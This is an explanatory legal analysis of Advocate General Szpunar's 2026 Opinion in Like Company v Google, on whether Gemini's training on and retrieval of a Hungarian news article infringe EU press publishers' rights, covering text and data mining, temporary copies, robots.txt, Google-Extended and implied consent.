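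Hengeler Mueller had announced that Szpunar would deliver the Opinion on 3 September 2026, but he delivered it two months later. It has 240 numbered points and 243 footnotes, according to Rijo. Szpunar acknowledges that it is much longer than usual and says this is because he decided to also discuss the hypothetical questions. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation. At the time of the hearing, Courthouse News reported that the judgment would probably follow several months after the Opinion.

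### Whether the Court should answer

The Court of Justice normally presumes that a national court's questions are relevant. It can refuse to answer if the requested interpretation clearly has no bearing on the dispute, if the problem is hypothetical, or if the national court has not supplied the facts and law needed for a useful answer. Szpunar addresses two doubts about this request, concerning Like Company's status and the vagueness of the reference, and finds it "admissible overall".

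Like Company's status matters because Article 15 protects publishers of press publications, not everyone who runs a website. In its press release, the Court calls the company an operator of web portals, which would not be enough on its own to qualify for protection. But the Budapest court describes it as a news publisher, incorporated in Hungary, that mainly published journalistic writing during the period in dispute. If Like Company also had editorial responsibility for its regularly updated portals, it would fit the Directive's definition well. Szpunar does not regard the company's status as a reason to reject the reference, and the Budapest court is responsible for establishing the facts about the company.

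The objection that the reference is vague is stronger, because its description of Gemini is confused and its questions have gaps. But a poorly drafted reference can still contain enough information for a useful answer. The Budapest court identified the parties, the right at stake, the user's prompt and the kind of answer that Like Company complains about. Szpunar was also able to compare the chatbot's answer with the article and identify statements that had no basis in it. These details are enough to discuss what a chatbot may do with an article, even if they don't make clear how Gemini was trained.

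Szpunar accepts the request overall but proposes that the Court reject questions 2 and 3 as hypothetical. According to the CJEU's press release on the Opinion, *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), his reasons are that there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of press publications.

He considers questions 1 and 4 relevant. He finds that Gemini has "presumably" used Like Company's articles to answer users, and that retrieval is an online use of a press publication. He also finds that Article 15 can apply without exceeding the territorial reach of EU law, and that the use is not "manifestly free". These findings concern whether the Court should answer the questions, and they set a low bar. A use that is not manifestly free may still be lawful once a court examines the article and Gemini's answer.

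If the judges agree with Szpunar, they will rule on the chatbot's answers and leave training for another case. The Budapest court could make a second reference if evidence of training on Like Company's articles emerged later, but that would remove only the first of Szpunar's two objections. Like Company would still have to persuade the Court that training is an online use of a press publication, or rely on a different right from the one it has invoked.

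## Whether Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles

Like Company says that Google used its articles to train the language models behind Gemini. The law firm William Fry reports that the publisher calls this copying systematic. The publisher argues that the text and data mining exception does not cover the copying, which it says caused economic harm and did not serve legitimate scientific research. The point about research is mistaken, because Article 4 of the CDSM Directive does not require a scientific purpose. Economic harm can matter under Article 4, through the three-step test, but only if Google copied the articles.

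### The evidence for training

The publisher's evidence is the chatbot's answer about the singer and the dolphins. Like Company reasons that the chatbot could not have described the article's contents without access to it. But a chatbot can access an article by retrieving it as well as by training on it, and Szpunar finds no support for the assumption that Google trained on Like Company's articles. According to *In Like Company v Google, Advocate General Szpunar argues that AI training*, an analysis of the Opinion that ChatGPT wrote and Hetzscholdt (2026) published, Szpunar considers retrieval the more plausible explanation (points 47 to 50).

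The prompt supports that view. It named the website and the story, which is enough for a search engine to find the page. A model working from training alone would have had to recall one short item from a local portal. Bonadio says the article was 579 words long and appeared only on Like Company's site. If so, any unusual detail the chatbot got right probably came from Like Company. But models most readily memorise passages that occur many times in their training data, so a text published in one place is unlikely to be memorised.

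The dates also make training less likely. In the summer of 2023, Bard ran on PaLM 2, a model Google had announced in May, more than two months before the dolphin article appeared. Unless Google updated the model in the meantime, any answer Bard gave about the dolphins that summer cannot have come from training on the article. But the date of the prompt is unknown, and Google could have trained a later model on the article.

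It is also possible that the chatbot never had the article. The prompt mentioned the singer, the dolphins and the lake, and a language model can write a plausible summary from those details alone. The details that Gemini invented fit this explanation, though a chatbot can also invent details when summarizing an article it has retrieved.

Google may still have used Like Company's portals as training data. Even Kluwer Copyright Blog, which attributed the answer to search, had "little doubt" that Bard's model had trained on large amounts of material from the public internet, much of it under copyright. That material may well have included a free Hungarian news site, but a court needs evidence that it did.

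### Whether training is an "online use"

Szpunar's other reason for calling questions 2 and 3 hypothetical would still apply if such evidence were found. Article 15(1) gives publishers rights only over the "online use" of their publications by online services. In his view, training is not an online use, because no reader receives anything from the publication during training, but retrieval is, because it happens while the service is answering someone.

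Like Company could reply by pointing to the wording of Article 4. Its text and data mining exception expressly limits the press publishers' right in Article 15(1) as well as the general right of reproduction. The legislature would have had no reason to mention the press publishers' right if mining could never infringe it. But some mining takes place within an online service, such as when a media monitoring company scans the morning's news for its clients. The reference to Article 15(1) can therefore serve a purpose even if training falls outside the right.

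If the judges agree with Szpunar on this point, no press publisher could use Article 15 against training. Journalists and other authors could still invoke their right of reproduction, which is not limited to online uses. His provisional remarks on training therefore deal with protected works in general, and matter more to authors and to publishers who have acquired authors' rights than to Like Company's current claim.

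### Training outside the European Union

Google says it trained the chatbot outside Hungary. Training it in another member state would make little difference, since every member state has to implement the same directives. Before he turns to copying, Szpunar considers the harder question of whether EU law can protect anyone against training outside the Union.

In MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), João Pedro Quintais, one of the scholars behind the European Copyright Society's comment, gave the conventional view that copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where the copying takes place applies. On this view, a developer that trains a model abroad does not have to follow EU rules on training, including publishers' opt-outs, even if it later releases the model in Europe.

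The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on the safety and marketing of AI systems, complicates this answer. A recital in its preamble says that developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU should respect EU copyright rules wherever they train, so that no company gains an advantage by training under laxer laws. Quintais thought the recital confused more than it clarified, though he acknowledged that the Act in practice makes respect for copyright a condition of entering the EU market. A regulator could then act against a developer that ignored opt-outs abroad, but the developer would not have infringed a publisher's rights in Hungary by ignoring them.

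Szpunar has taken a broad view of territorial reach before. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* describes his Opinion in *Grand Production*, a case about television programmes that a streaming platform retransmitted online. He indicated that a member state's copyright law could apply if people there could access the programmes, even if the original broadcast was directed at a country outside the EU. The Court never ruled, because the referring court withdrew its questions. His reasoning fits Gemini's answers, which Hungarian users can read, much better than it fits an inaccessible training dataset on a foreign server.

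### Copies made before and during training

On the first part of question 2, Szpunar concludes that training on protected works involves reproducing them. This is hard to dispute because, as Hacker pointed out on Verfassungsblog, developers have to copy texts before a system can process them. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025), an article on the reference, also argues that training may involve reproduction under the InfoSoc Directive.

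According to William Fry, Google told the Budapest court that Gemini does not store or retrieve copies of articles, and that Google tokenises its training data. Tokenising replaces each word or fragment with a number from a fixed list. The numbers stay in the article's order, so anyone with the list can turn them back into text. The InfoSoc Directive covers copies in any form, including tokenised ones. Google's argument is stronger for the finished model, which does not contain the original text or the sequence of numbers as a separate file.

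### Whether the model is itself a copy

Szpunar examines the trained model separately from the copies made to train it. If the model itself counts as a copy of its training texts, a company that trained it in the United States would make a new copy in the EU by installing it on a server in Ireland. The place of training would then matter much less. Developers would also find it harder to rely on the text and data mining exception, which lets them keep copies only for as long as the mining requires, because a model may remain in service for years.

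GEMA, a collecting society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT repeated the lyrics of German songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court accepted that the exception covers training, but found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that this was a further reproduction, which the exception did not cover. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) stressed that the judgment confirms developers' freedom to train as long as the model does not memorise its training material.

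The finding about memorisation is controversial. Freshfields, a law firm, criticised the court for assuming that the lyrics must be "stored" in the model instead of hearing technical experts. The firm thought the court's view of training itself matched majority opinion. If a model can produce a whole song from a short prompt, something in its weights must make that possible. The dispute is about whether the weights are therefore a copy of the song or only enable the model to produce one.

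*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the IPKat, proposes another defence for developers, arguing that memorisation is an unintended error that the law could treat as an incidental inclusion. The InfoSoc Directive lets member states permit the incidental inclusion of a work in other material, such as a painting in the background of a film scene. The comparison is plausible for a stray sentence but less convincing for a complete lyric that any user can retrieve.

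### Why the mining exception covers training

Szpunar's view that developers may as a rule train on protected works without permission rests on the wording, context and purpose of Article 4. The wording helps developers because training fits the Directive's definition of mining. Training analyses text automatically, and the resulting weights record patterns in it. The definition does not require the information to be the final product, and people have long used the results of mining to build things, so training fits even if a chatbot's developer wants a machine that writes rather than information about language.

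The AI Act supports the same reading. Hannes Snellman, a law firm, notes that the Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect reservations that rightholders make under Article 4. This duty would make little sense if Article 4 had nothing to do with training. The argument is not conclusive, because a 2024 law cannot by itself settle what legislators meant in 2019. Henna Virkkunen, an Executive Vice-President of the European Commission, has also said that AI training benefits from the exception, according to CEPA, a think tank. Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code* reports that the Budapest Court of Appeal has treated large-scale scraping and indexing of websites as mining under Article 4. That ruling did not concern training, but it suggests that Hungarian courts do not read the exception narrowly.

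Rosati (2025) took a more restrictive position in *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI*, arguing that the mining exceptions themselves do not permit every kind of unlicensed AI development. Szpunar does not claim that they do, and he would apply Article 4 subject to two conditions, which KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) summarises. A developer must have lawful access to the texts, so it may not collect them from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites or circumvent technical protection, and it must respect opt-outs.

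Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a common way to opt out and also mentions Google-Extended, a robots.txt setting that lets a website refuse the use of its pages for training Gemini. Even a reservation in a website's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. A sentence in Hungarian that no crawler could interpret in 2023 might therefore be a valid reservation today, because language models can now interpret such sentences easily.

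Google introduced Google-Extended only in September 2023, more than three months into the period covered by Like Company's claim. Before then, publishers had no dedicated setting for keeping their articles out of Google's models while staying in Google Search. Opting out through robots.txt also does not remove what a model has already learned from an article.

### The three-step test

An exception that covers training on its wording must still pass the three-step test. Szpunar concludes that it does, at every step.

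The test allows exceptions only in certain special cases. An exception can be special because its limits are clear, even if many companies use it to train commercial models on much of the public web. Article 4 permits copying only for one kind of activity, from material that the developer may lawfully access, and while the rightholder has not objected.

The exception must also not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, meaning the ordinary ways rightholders earn money from it. Publishers can point out that some AI companies already pay for training data. According to Schrepel, Szpunar acknowledges at point 122 that a market for training licences exists. If newspapers now ordinarily sell such licences, free training reduces what they earn from them.

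That objection is serious but partly circular. A rightholder could in theory sell a licence for almost any use, so if every lost fee counted as a conflict, hardly any exception would pass the test. Article 4 also allows a licensing market, because a developer needs permission from publishers who opt out. But that market favours publishers who know how to opt out and whose articles a developer would miss. A large newspaper can reserve its rights and negotiate, while a small portal that does the same may disappear from the training data without earning anything.

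Publishers also fear that models trained on their articles will produce texts that compete with them. Szpunar answers at point 130 that copyright does not protect against competition as such. A newspaper cannot stop a rival's reporters from reading its articles to learn how to write better ones. Developers use articles this way on a scale that no newsroom could match. That may be a reason for new legislation, but producing millions of competing texts does not make any of them a copy.

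The last step forbids only unreasonable prejudice to rightholders' legitimate interests, so some loss is allowed. Szpunar concedes at point 135 that free training would reduce licensing revenue, but observes at point 137 that individual licences would involve considerable transaction costs. A developer would have to find the owner of each text and agree on a price. Negotiating a licence for a 579-word article about a singer's dolphins could easily cost more than the licence itself.

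High transaction costs are a good reason not to negotiate with every publisher, but a weaker reason not to pay them. Collecting societies such as GEMA exist to reduce those costs by licensing many works at once for a set fee. Szpunar recognises at point 151 that a tariff may be preferable to separate agreements where transaction costs are high. Article 4 contains no such tariff, so payment would require new legislation. CEPA reports that the European Parliament is exploring whether to make AI developers license copyrighted material.

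Schrepel, writing from a competition law perspective, objects that the Opinion offers little evidence for its claims about markets. It makes such claims at 34 points and cites nothing for 18 of them. None of its sources measures licence prices. Schrepel does not conclude that the claims are wrong, and calls several of them standard. But whether the harm to publishers is unreasonable depends on how much licensing income they would lose and how much licensing would cost developers. Without figures for either, this last step is the least secure part of Szpunar's reasoning on training.

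### What Like Company would need to revive the claim

GEMA's lawsuit against OpenAI shows what better evidence could look like, but its help to Like Company is limited. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* notes that nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. The court used ChatGPT's near-verbatim answers to establish that the models had memorised them, whereas Like Company would have to use an answer to prove the training itself. The Munich judgment also does not bind the Budapest court. It was a first-instance ruling, open to appeal, and concerned only GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

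A long, nearly word-for-word passage from one of Like Company's articles would still be strong evidence of training, because a model is very unlikely to produce several hundred matching words by chance. The chatbot would have to produce the passage with web search switched off, since otherwise retrieval would explain the match. Such evidence would be difficult to find now because Google has replaced the models it used in 2023 and 2024. The publisher would need answers saved at the time or access to the old models.

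Records of Google's visits to the portals would be weaker evidence. The Opinion notes that Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a recorded visit does not show what Google did with the page. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, and Szpunar refers to this duty when discussing how rightholders can check whether developers respect their opt-outs. But providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and a summary need not list every small website. Like Company could instead ask the Budapest court to order Google to disclose its training records. Under the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, it would first have to present reasonably available evidence to support its claim, and a Gemini answer that could just as easily have come from retrieval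 may not be enough.

Even if Like Company proved that Google had trained Gemini on its articles, it would still face the problem of "online use". It could try to avoid that problem by relying on the journalists' copyright, if they had transferred the necessary rights, but it has told the Court that it is not claiming copyright. It would also have to deal with Article 4. The articles were free to read, so Google could probably show lawful access easily. Like Company's best chance would be to prove that it had reserved its rights in machine-readable form before Google collected the articles, or that a model had memorised them as OpenAI's models had memorised the songs.

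## The copies made when Gemini retrieves an article

If Gemini found the dolphin article through a web search, it copied the article when the user asked the question. Szpunar treats that copying as a possible infringement, separate from anything the user reads. Whether it infringes depends largely on how Gemini obtained the article.

### Why Szpunar presumes retrieval

The Budapest court did not establish how Gemini produced its answer, so Szpunar presumes that Gemini retrieved the article. The wording of the prompt makes a search the obvious explanation.

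Google's position is less clear. Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case* reports that Google denies that Gemini retrieves copies of the original content, yet Google also says that the chatbot relies on Google Search. The denial makes sense if it describes only the language model. If Google meant that no search took place, then anything the answer got right came from the prompt, guesswork or training. If it came from training, that would help Like Company with the claim that Szpunar considers unsupported.

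The Court of Justice can answer questions 1 and 4 on the presumption that Gemini obtained the article, but the Budapest court would still need to find that it did. The invented details in Gemini's answer leave some doubt about that. Google's own records would be the best evidence.

### Where copies can arise

Google's crawler visits web pages and stores their text in an index for its search engine, so the first copy of an article may exist long before anyone asks Gemini a question. Google's documentation for website owners describes grounding as giving the model content from that index when a user enters a prompt, so Gemini may not need to visit the publisher's site again.

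When the user asks a question, the system selects a page or passages from it and holds the text in a server's memory. It then converts the text into tokens and adds them to the model's input. While the model writes, the system also keeps numerical representations of that input in memory to avoid reprocessing the whole input for every new word. If the user asks a follow-up question, the system may need the article's text again.

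The InfoSoc Directive's definition of reproduction covers most of these steps because it includes temporary and partial copies in any form. The numerical representations are a harder case, for the same reason as a model's weights, although the system computes them from the retrieved text and needs them only briefly. Like Company agreed to let search engines display its content, so its complaint is weaker against the copy in the search index than against the later copies, which Google makes for the chatbot.

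The exclusion for very short extracts does not necessarily cover those later copies. Bonadio, in a paper that Google funded, relies on it to defend the short summaries that users read. But to write a two-sentence summary, the system may first have copied all 579 words of the dolphin article. The exclusion could cover the copy used to write the summary only if the search engine passed on no more than a sentence or so.

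Szpunar concludes that retrieving an article may involve technical reproductions, which are either "legally relevant or freely permitted", depending on the circumstances. A copy is legally relevant if the publisher has a right to refuse it.

### Why retrieval is an online use

Szpunar counts retrieval, but not training, as an online use. Google could object that nobody outside the company sees these copies, so no online use takes place until the answer appears. But the media monitoring services that helped prompt the new right also copy and search articles internally before they send anything to a client.

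A publisher's decision to put an article online does not change this. On 19 November 2026, Szpunar delivered an Opinion in *Streamz*, in which subsidiaries of Google, Meta, Spotify and other companies are challenging a Belgian law on payments to publishers, authors and performers. According to the CJEU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he considers that the press publishers' right does not apply when publishers make their own publications available on an online service. However, he regards a provider's reuse of a publication that is already online as "an autonomous act" within that right. A newspaper that posts an article on a social network therefore has no claim under Article 15 against the network for showing that post. If a chatbot fetches the same article from the newspaper's website, the provider is making its own use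 of the article. Neither the *Streamz* Opinion nor the one on Gemini is binding, and both come from the same Advocate General, so *Streamz* is not independent support.

### When the servers are abroad

Szpunar also finds that Article 15(1) can regulate retrieval without breaching the principle of territoriality. Google accepted at the hearing that Hungarian law could govern the chatbot's answers. The question is harder for the technical reproductions, because they are made on servers that may be in Finland or the United States.

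In *Football Dataco v Sportradar* (2012), a company sent data about British football matches from servers in Germany and Austria to users in the United Kingdom, and the owners of the database sued there. The Court of Justice held that the act took place not only where the servers stood but also in the country whose public the company was targeting, since a company could otherwise escape that country's law by putting its server elsewhere. In *Like Company*, Google Ireland offers Gemini to users in Hungary, and the user asked for a summary in Hungarian of an article on a Hungarian portal.

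*Football Dataco*, however, concerned material sent to users, whereas a technical reproduction stays on the server. If a court analyses each act separately, as Google's lawyers urged at the hearing, a copy made in the United States falls under American law even when the answer appears on a screen in Budapest. If it treats retrieval and answer as one operation, it can apply Hungarian law to both. Szpunar's questions about the whole chain of actions pointed towards this second approach. That approach is more persuasive for retrieval than for training, because in retrieval the system makes the copy to answer a particular user's question.

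### The exemption for temporary copies

The InfoSoc Directive's exemption for temporary copies also applies to the press publishers' right, under Article 15(3) of the CDSM Directive. The Court of Justice has already considered this exemption in a case about a service similar to news retrieval. Infopaq, a Danish media monitoring company, scanned newspapers, converted the images into text and searched that text for its clients' keywords. It then printed each keyword with the five words on either side.

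In its first ruling on Infopaq, in 2009, the Court held that a copy is transient only if the system deletes it automatically once it is no longer needed for the process. The printouts failed this condition because a person had to throw them away. In 2012 the Court accepted that copying articles to help Infopaq's staff summarize them could be a lawful use, since EU law does not restrict writing such summaries. It also held that copies do not acquire economic significance of their own merely by making a lawful activity more efficient.

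These rulings help Google. If its system deletes the retrieved text after answering, the copies are transient, and a summary that reports only facts is a lawful use. The text in the search index is harder to defend as transient, because Google keeps it to answer later searches. Google is also less certain to meet the economic condition than Infopaq, whose copies saved its employees time. Gemini's copies supply fresh news to a service that competes with newspapers for readers, and a court could see that as an advantage beyond efficiency.

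Access matters because the use must be lawful. In *Stichting Brein v Wullems* (2017), the Court considered a media player with links to pirated films. It refused to exempt the temporary copies made during streaming, partly because buyers deliberately sought out material that the rightholders had not authorised. A similar objection would apply to a chatbot that gets around a paywall, even if its summary contained only facts. The exemption would also fail if the answer itself infringed the publisher's right, since the temporary copy would then serve an unlawful use.

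### The mining exception

Google's other defence, the text and data mining exception, expressly requires lawful access. A subscription can provide that access under the Directive's preamble, so a chatbot company that pays for a newspaper's archive can meet this condition. The publisher may still opt out of the exception.

It is less clear that retrieval counts as mining. The system analyses text automatically to generate information, such as the score of a football match, which fits the wording of the definition. But mining usually looks for patterns across many texts, whereas a chatbot retrieves a particular article for what it reports. Szpunar's view that the exception generally applies concerns training. The European Copyright Society points out that retrieved data does not generally form part of a model's learning, which is a reason not to assume that Szpunar's view extends to retrieval.

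The two defences also differ in that a publisher can defeat the mining exception with a valid opt-out but cannot opt out of the exemption for temporary copies. If Gemini's copies qualify for that exemption, Google does not need the mining exception.

### Which barriers count

According to the CJEU's press release on the Opinion, the access test is whether the chatbot reached the publication unlawfully, in particular by circumventing effective technical measures, such as a paywall, that restrict access to the publication or scraping of it. Under Article 6 of the InfoSoc Directive, a measure is effective if the rightholder uses it to control the use of the material, for instance through access control or encryption, and it achieves its protective purpose in normal operation. A measure can be effective without being unbreakable, because otherwise no effective measure could ever be circumvented.

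Applied to the barriers that publishers commonly use, the test gives these results:

| Barrier | How a bot could get past it | Does this count as circumvention? |
|---|---|---|
| Paywall or login | Using someone else's account, or exploiting a flaw that exposes the text | Yes |
| Server that refuses known bots | Posing as an ordinary browser or hiding its internet address | Very probably, since the test includes measures against scraping |
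| robots.txt | Ignoring the file | Uncertain |
| Ban in the terms of use | Ignoring the ban | Probably not, though the ban may be a valid opt-out from mining |

The uncertainty about robots.txt matters because so many publishers rely on it. A bot can ignore the file without bypassing any technical barrier. In Ziff Davis's lawsuit against OpenAI, a federal court in New York compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, and held that ignoring it was not circumvention under American law. EU case law offers some support for this result. In *VG Bild-Kunst* (2021), a dispute about displaying a library's images on other websites, the Court of Justice held that rightholders who want to restrict such displays must use effective technical measures. One of its reasons was that internet users would otherwise struggle to find out whether a rightholder objected. That reason is weaker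 here, because software can read a robots.txt file instantly.

Szpunar's remarks give some support to both sides on whether robots.txt is an effective measure. When discussing training, he treats it as an opt-out, separately from the circumvention of technical protection. At point 227, which Schrepel quotes, he mentions robots.txt alongside "other measures designed to block those bots", but he is rejecting Google's argument about implied consent there, so the remark does not settle the question. A publisher that wants to be sure of protection should make its server refuse the bots, although blocking Google's bots can also affect how its site appears in search results.

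A publisher also has to choose a signal that covers retrieval. KIberblick points out that a joint robots.txt signal, which OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect, applies only to training. According to Google's current documentation, Google-Extended lets a website refuse the use of its pages for grounding in the Gemini app as well as for training.

### When the answer contains only facts

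The press release says that infringement of the reproduction right depends on "two factors", access and the form of the answer. Schrepel, Rijo and KIberblick all present these as alternatives, though the wording could also mean that a court has to weigh them together. The structure of the Opinion supports treating them as alternatives, because Szpunar examines the technical reproductions before he turns to the answer. On that reading, unlawful access is enough for infringement, even if the answer repeats only facts.

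Suppose a regional newspaper puts an investigation into hospital waiting times behind a paywall. A bot that fetches articles for a chatbot exploits a flaw in the paywall and copies the full text. The chatbot then tells a user that the average wait for a hip operation has risen from five months to nine. The answer uses one fact and none of the newspaper's wording, but the copy on the server infringes the publisher's right. If the newspaper had given the same figure in a free preview and the bot had read only that, it would not have circumvented the paywall.

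If the newspaper instead publishes the whole investigation for free, with no restriction on bots, and the chatbot fetches it and gives the same answer, both the technical reproduction and the answer are then permitted. The newspaper still loses the same reader.

The publisher can refuse the copying of its article from behind the paywall, but it does not control the facts in the article. The chatbot may report the waiting times if it learns them from the hospital, a rival newspaper or a paying subscriber who posts them online. The same sentence can therefore be lawful in one case and the product of an infringement in the other. Schrepel reports that Szpunar also gives an economic reason at point 234. He says that chatbots that circumvent access restrictions threaten publishers and add little value. This is plausible, but figures on lost subscriptions would make it more convincing.

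Proving such an infringement could be difficult. The publisher cannot see the copy, and an answer made only of facts may have come from another source. As evidence, the publisher would need its own server logs or an answer containing a detail that had appeared only behind its paywall.

The question is harder when a publisher gives Google access only for search. Many newspapers let Google's search crawler read the full text of their paywalled articles so that people can find them in search results. If Gemini then uses that text from the search index, Google has not circumvented the paywall. But the words "in particular" in the press release suggest that access can be unlawful without circumvention, so a court could still find that Google exceeded its permission.

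### How Like Company's portal was protected

Balatonkornyeke.hu had no paywall, and visitors could read its article about the singer's dolphins without an account. Bots could too, unless the portal blocked them.

The CJEU's press release does not mention Like Company blocking bots or reserving its rights. The company is unlikely to have blocked Google's bots completely, because the same bots serve Google's search engine, which Like Company allowed to display its content.

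Like Company might still have objected in another way, either by using Google-Extended from September 2023 or by prohibiting automated copying in its terms of use. The Budapest court could look for both in archived versions of the portal's robots.txt file and terms. It would also have to check the date of the prompt, because an objection added in 2024 could not affect an answer Gemini gave in 2023.

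Even a valid reservation would probably not make Google's access to the dolphin article unlawful. It would remove the mining exception as a defence, but the page would still have been open to anyone, and Google could still rely on the exemption for temporary copies. To succeed on access alone, Like Company would need to show that Google got past a barrier on one of the publisher's portals or otherwise reached the articles unlawfully.

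## Whether an open website counts as consent

Google's broadest defence is that publishers who leave their articles open to bots, including Like Company, implicitly consent to the articles' use in chatbot answers. Such consent would cover both the copies Gemini makes during retrieval and the answer the user reads, so Google would not need any of the exceptions.

Like Company says it allowed search engines to display its content and agreed to nothing else. Its lawyer told the judges that Google had used its articles "without consent and compensation", according to Courthouse News. Corint Media, a German collecting society for press publishers, and the Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group, made the same argument to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). They said publishers had let Google crawl their pages only so that it could display and link to them in search results, according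 to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a decision on how Google must treat publishers.

### When silence amounts to consent

A 2010 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice gives Google's argument some support. The court rejected an artist's claim over thumbnails of her pictures in Google's image search. She had put the pictures on her website without blocking search engines, and the court held that she had to expect image search engines to use them in the usual ways. But a chatbot's summary was hardly a usual use of a news article in July 2023, when Bard had only just become available in Hungary.

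The Court of Justice set a stricter standard in *Soulier and Doke* (2016), a case about a French scheme for digitising out-of-print books. It accepted that an author's consent can be implicit, but only if the author actually knows about the planned use and how to forbid it. A publisher that opened its site to Google's crawler years before Bard existed had no such information. Google can point out that, in the same judgment, the Court treated journalists who publish on an open newspaper website as having in effect authorised access by all internet users. However, that remark drew on a case about links, which take the reader to the article.

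The CDSM Directive gives another reason to doubt that an open website counts as consent. Article 4 lets a company mine lawfully accessible text unless the publisher objects. The legislature could have written a similar rule into Article 15 but did not. If leaving a site open were enough, publishers would have to opt out to protect a right that is supposed to require permission in advance.

According to Schrepel, Szpunar rejects implied consent at point 227 because blocking the bots that collect pages for chatbots "may affect the display of the website concerned in search engines". Those bots do not differ fundamentally from the ones that index pages for search, and Google uses the same bots for both. A publisher may therefore leave its site open simply because it wants people to find it. Szpunar also says, at point 159, that the web rested on a bargain in which publishers accepted crawling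 in return for traffic. A chatbot that answers readers directly uses the crawled pages without necessarily sending readers to the publisher's site.

Even without implied consent, Google needs permission only for uses that would otherwise infringe the publisher's right. Gemini could repeat the facts in the dolphin article without Like Company's consent, but the portal's openness did not give Google a licence to reuse the article's form of expression.

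### Google's controls during the claim period

Googlebot, Google's main crawler, collects pages for both search and Gemini. The Association of Online Publishers told the CMA that Microsoft and OpenAI use separate bots for different purposes, which lets a publisher allow one use and refuse another. Googlebot is also much harder to refuse because of its large share of web crawling. The CMA cites an estimate that it made about half of all web crawls in May 2025.

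Between June 2023 and May 2024, a publisher that wanted to limit Google's use of its pages had these main options:

| Control | When available | Effect on search | Effect on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot in robots.txt | Throughout | Pages could drop out of the results or appear without a description | Google could not collect new text from the pages for either service |
| A "noindex" tag on a page | Throughout | The page disappeared from the results | The page left the index that retrieval relies on |
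| A "nosnippet" tag on a page | Throughout | The link appeared without a text preview | Google promised none |
| Google-Extended in robots.txt | From 28 September 2023 | None | Google would not use the pages to train later models; the effect on retrieval was unclear |

Google-Extended was the only one of these designed for publishers that wanted to stay in search but keep their articles out of Google's chatbot. A publisher adds the name to its robots.txt file and lists the parts of the site it wants to withhold. Google-Extended is not a separate bot, so Googlebot still visits and copies those pages, but Google promises not to use them for certain AI services. The publisher cannot check this from its server logs, because Googlebot's visits look the same either way.

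When Google launched Google-Extended, it described the setting as a way for websites to decide whether to help improve Bard and the models behind it. That description fits training but does not mention fetching an article to answer a user's question, a use that Google's current documentation also covers. Even if Like Company had used Google-Extended in late 2023, the Budapest court would still need to find out whether the setting kept articles out of Bard's answers at the time.

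The control does not currently cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, because Google treats them as part of search. It also combines training and retrieval in one setting, so a publisher cannot let Gemini cite its articles while refusing to let Google train on them. Google defended this to the CMA by warning that publishers could free-ride, staying in the chatbot's answers to keep their traffic while withholding the articles that make such products possible. The CMA did not require Google to split the setting.

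The launch date matters for implied consent. For the first eleven weeks after Bard opened in Hungary, a publisher could not opt out of it without risking its place in Google Search. The dolphin article appeared during those weeks. In March 2024, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Google €250 million for breaking commitments about its negotiations with publishers. It found that Google had obstructed those negotiations by offering publishers no way to opt out of Bard without affecting the display of their articles on other Google services.

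Google's argument is stronger for the months after September 2023, when refusing required only a small change to a text file. Even then, a publisher had to know that the setting existed and what it did. In 2026 the CMA was still concerned that publishers were unsure how Google-Extended worked in practice, so it is difficult to treat a small portal's failure to use it in 2023 as a deliberate choice.

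### A "strong bargaining position"

Szpunar then argues that his reading of Article 15 strikes a fair balance between the interests involved. Publishers can block bots and sue over answers that reuse an article too recognisably, while chatbots may report the news. At point 233 he suggests that chatbot answers may complement the press instead of replacing it. A chatbot with good links could, for example, lead readers to a local portal they had never heard of.

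He concludes at point 235 that his interpretation leaves publishers in "a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news accurately. Publishers that can withhold their articles should be able to charge for them.

Schrepel tested the economic claims behind this reasoning in an audit published on 16 November 2026. He went through the Opinion point by point and listed each claim Szpunar makes in his own voice about matters such as licensing, traffic, bargaining or the adequacy of technical measures, along with its source, if it had one. A second person then read the Opinion without seeing the first list and followed a broader instruction about what to include. The final list reconciles the two readings.

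Of the 34 claims on that list, 18 have no source. For the other 16, Szpunar cites academic writing, two Advocates General's Opinions, American court rulings, studies by the EU's intellectual property office and a parliament, two press reports, and blog posts by Google and the internet company Cloudflare. Only one citation includes a figure, which concerns "zero-click" searches, those that end without the user visiting a website. The figure comes from a marketing website, and Szpunar notes that Google disputes it. He cites no competition authority, although the French, German, Spanish and British authorities and the European Commission have all examined dealings between Google and publishers since 2020.

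An Advocate General interprets legislation and does not usually commission market research, so missing sources alone do not discredit the Opinion. The missing sources matter most at point 235, where the fairness of the proposed rule depends partly on whether publishers can bargain in practice.

Schrepel argues that they cannot, and that Szpunar himself gives the reason at point 227. Economists judge a bargaining position by what each side can do if the talks fail. A publisher that blocks Google's bots risks losing the search engine that brings it most of its readers. If Google loses one publisher, it can base its answers on another's articles. So, in Schrepel's view, only Google can hold out in the talks.

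Now that Google-Extended covers retrieval, a publisher can withhold its articles from Gemini without leaving Google Search, so Schrepel overstates what the publisher loses by doing so. His argument fits Bard's first months in Hungary better, and it also fits AI Overviews, which Google-Extended does not cover. His other point, that Google can turn to another publisher, does not depend on the bots.

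### What the regulators found

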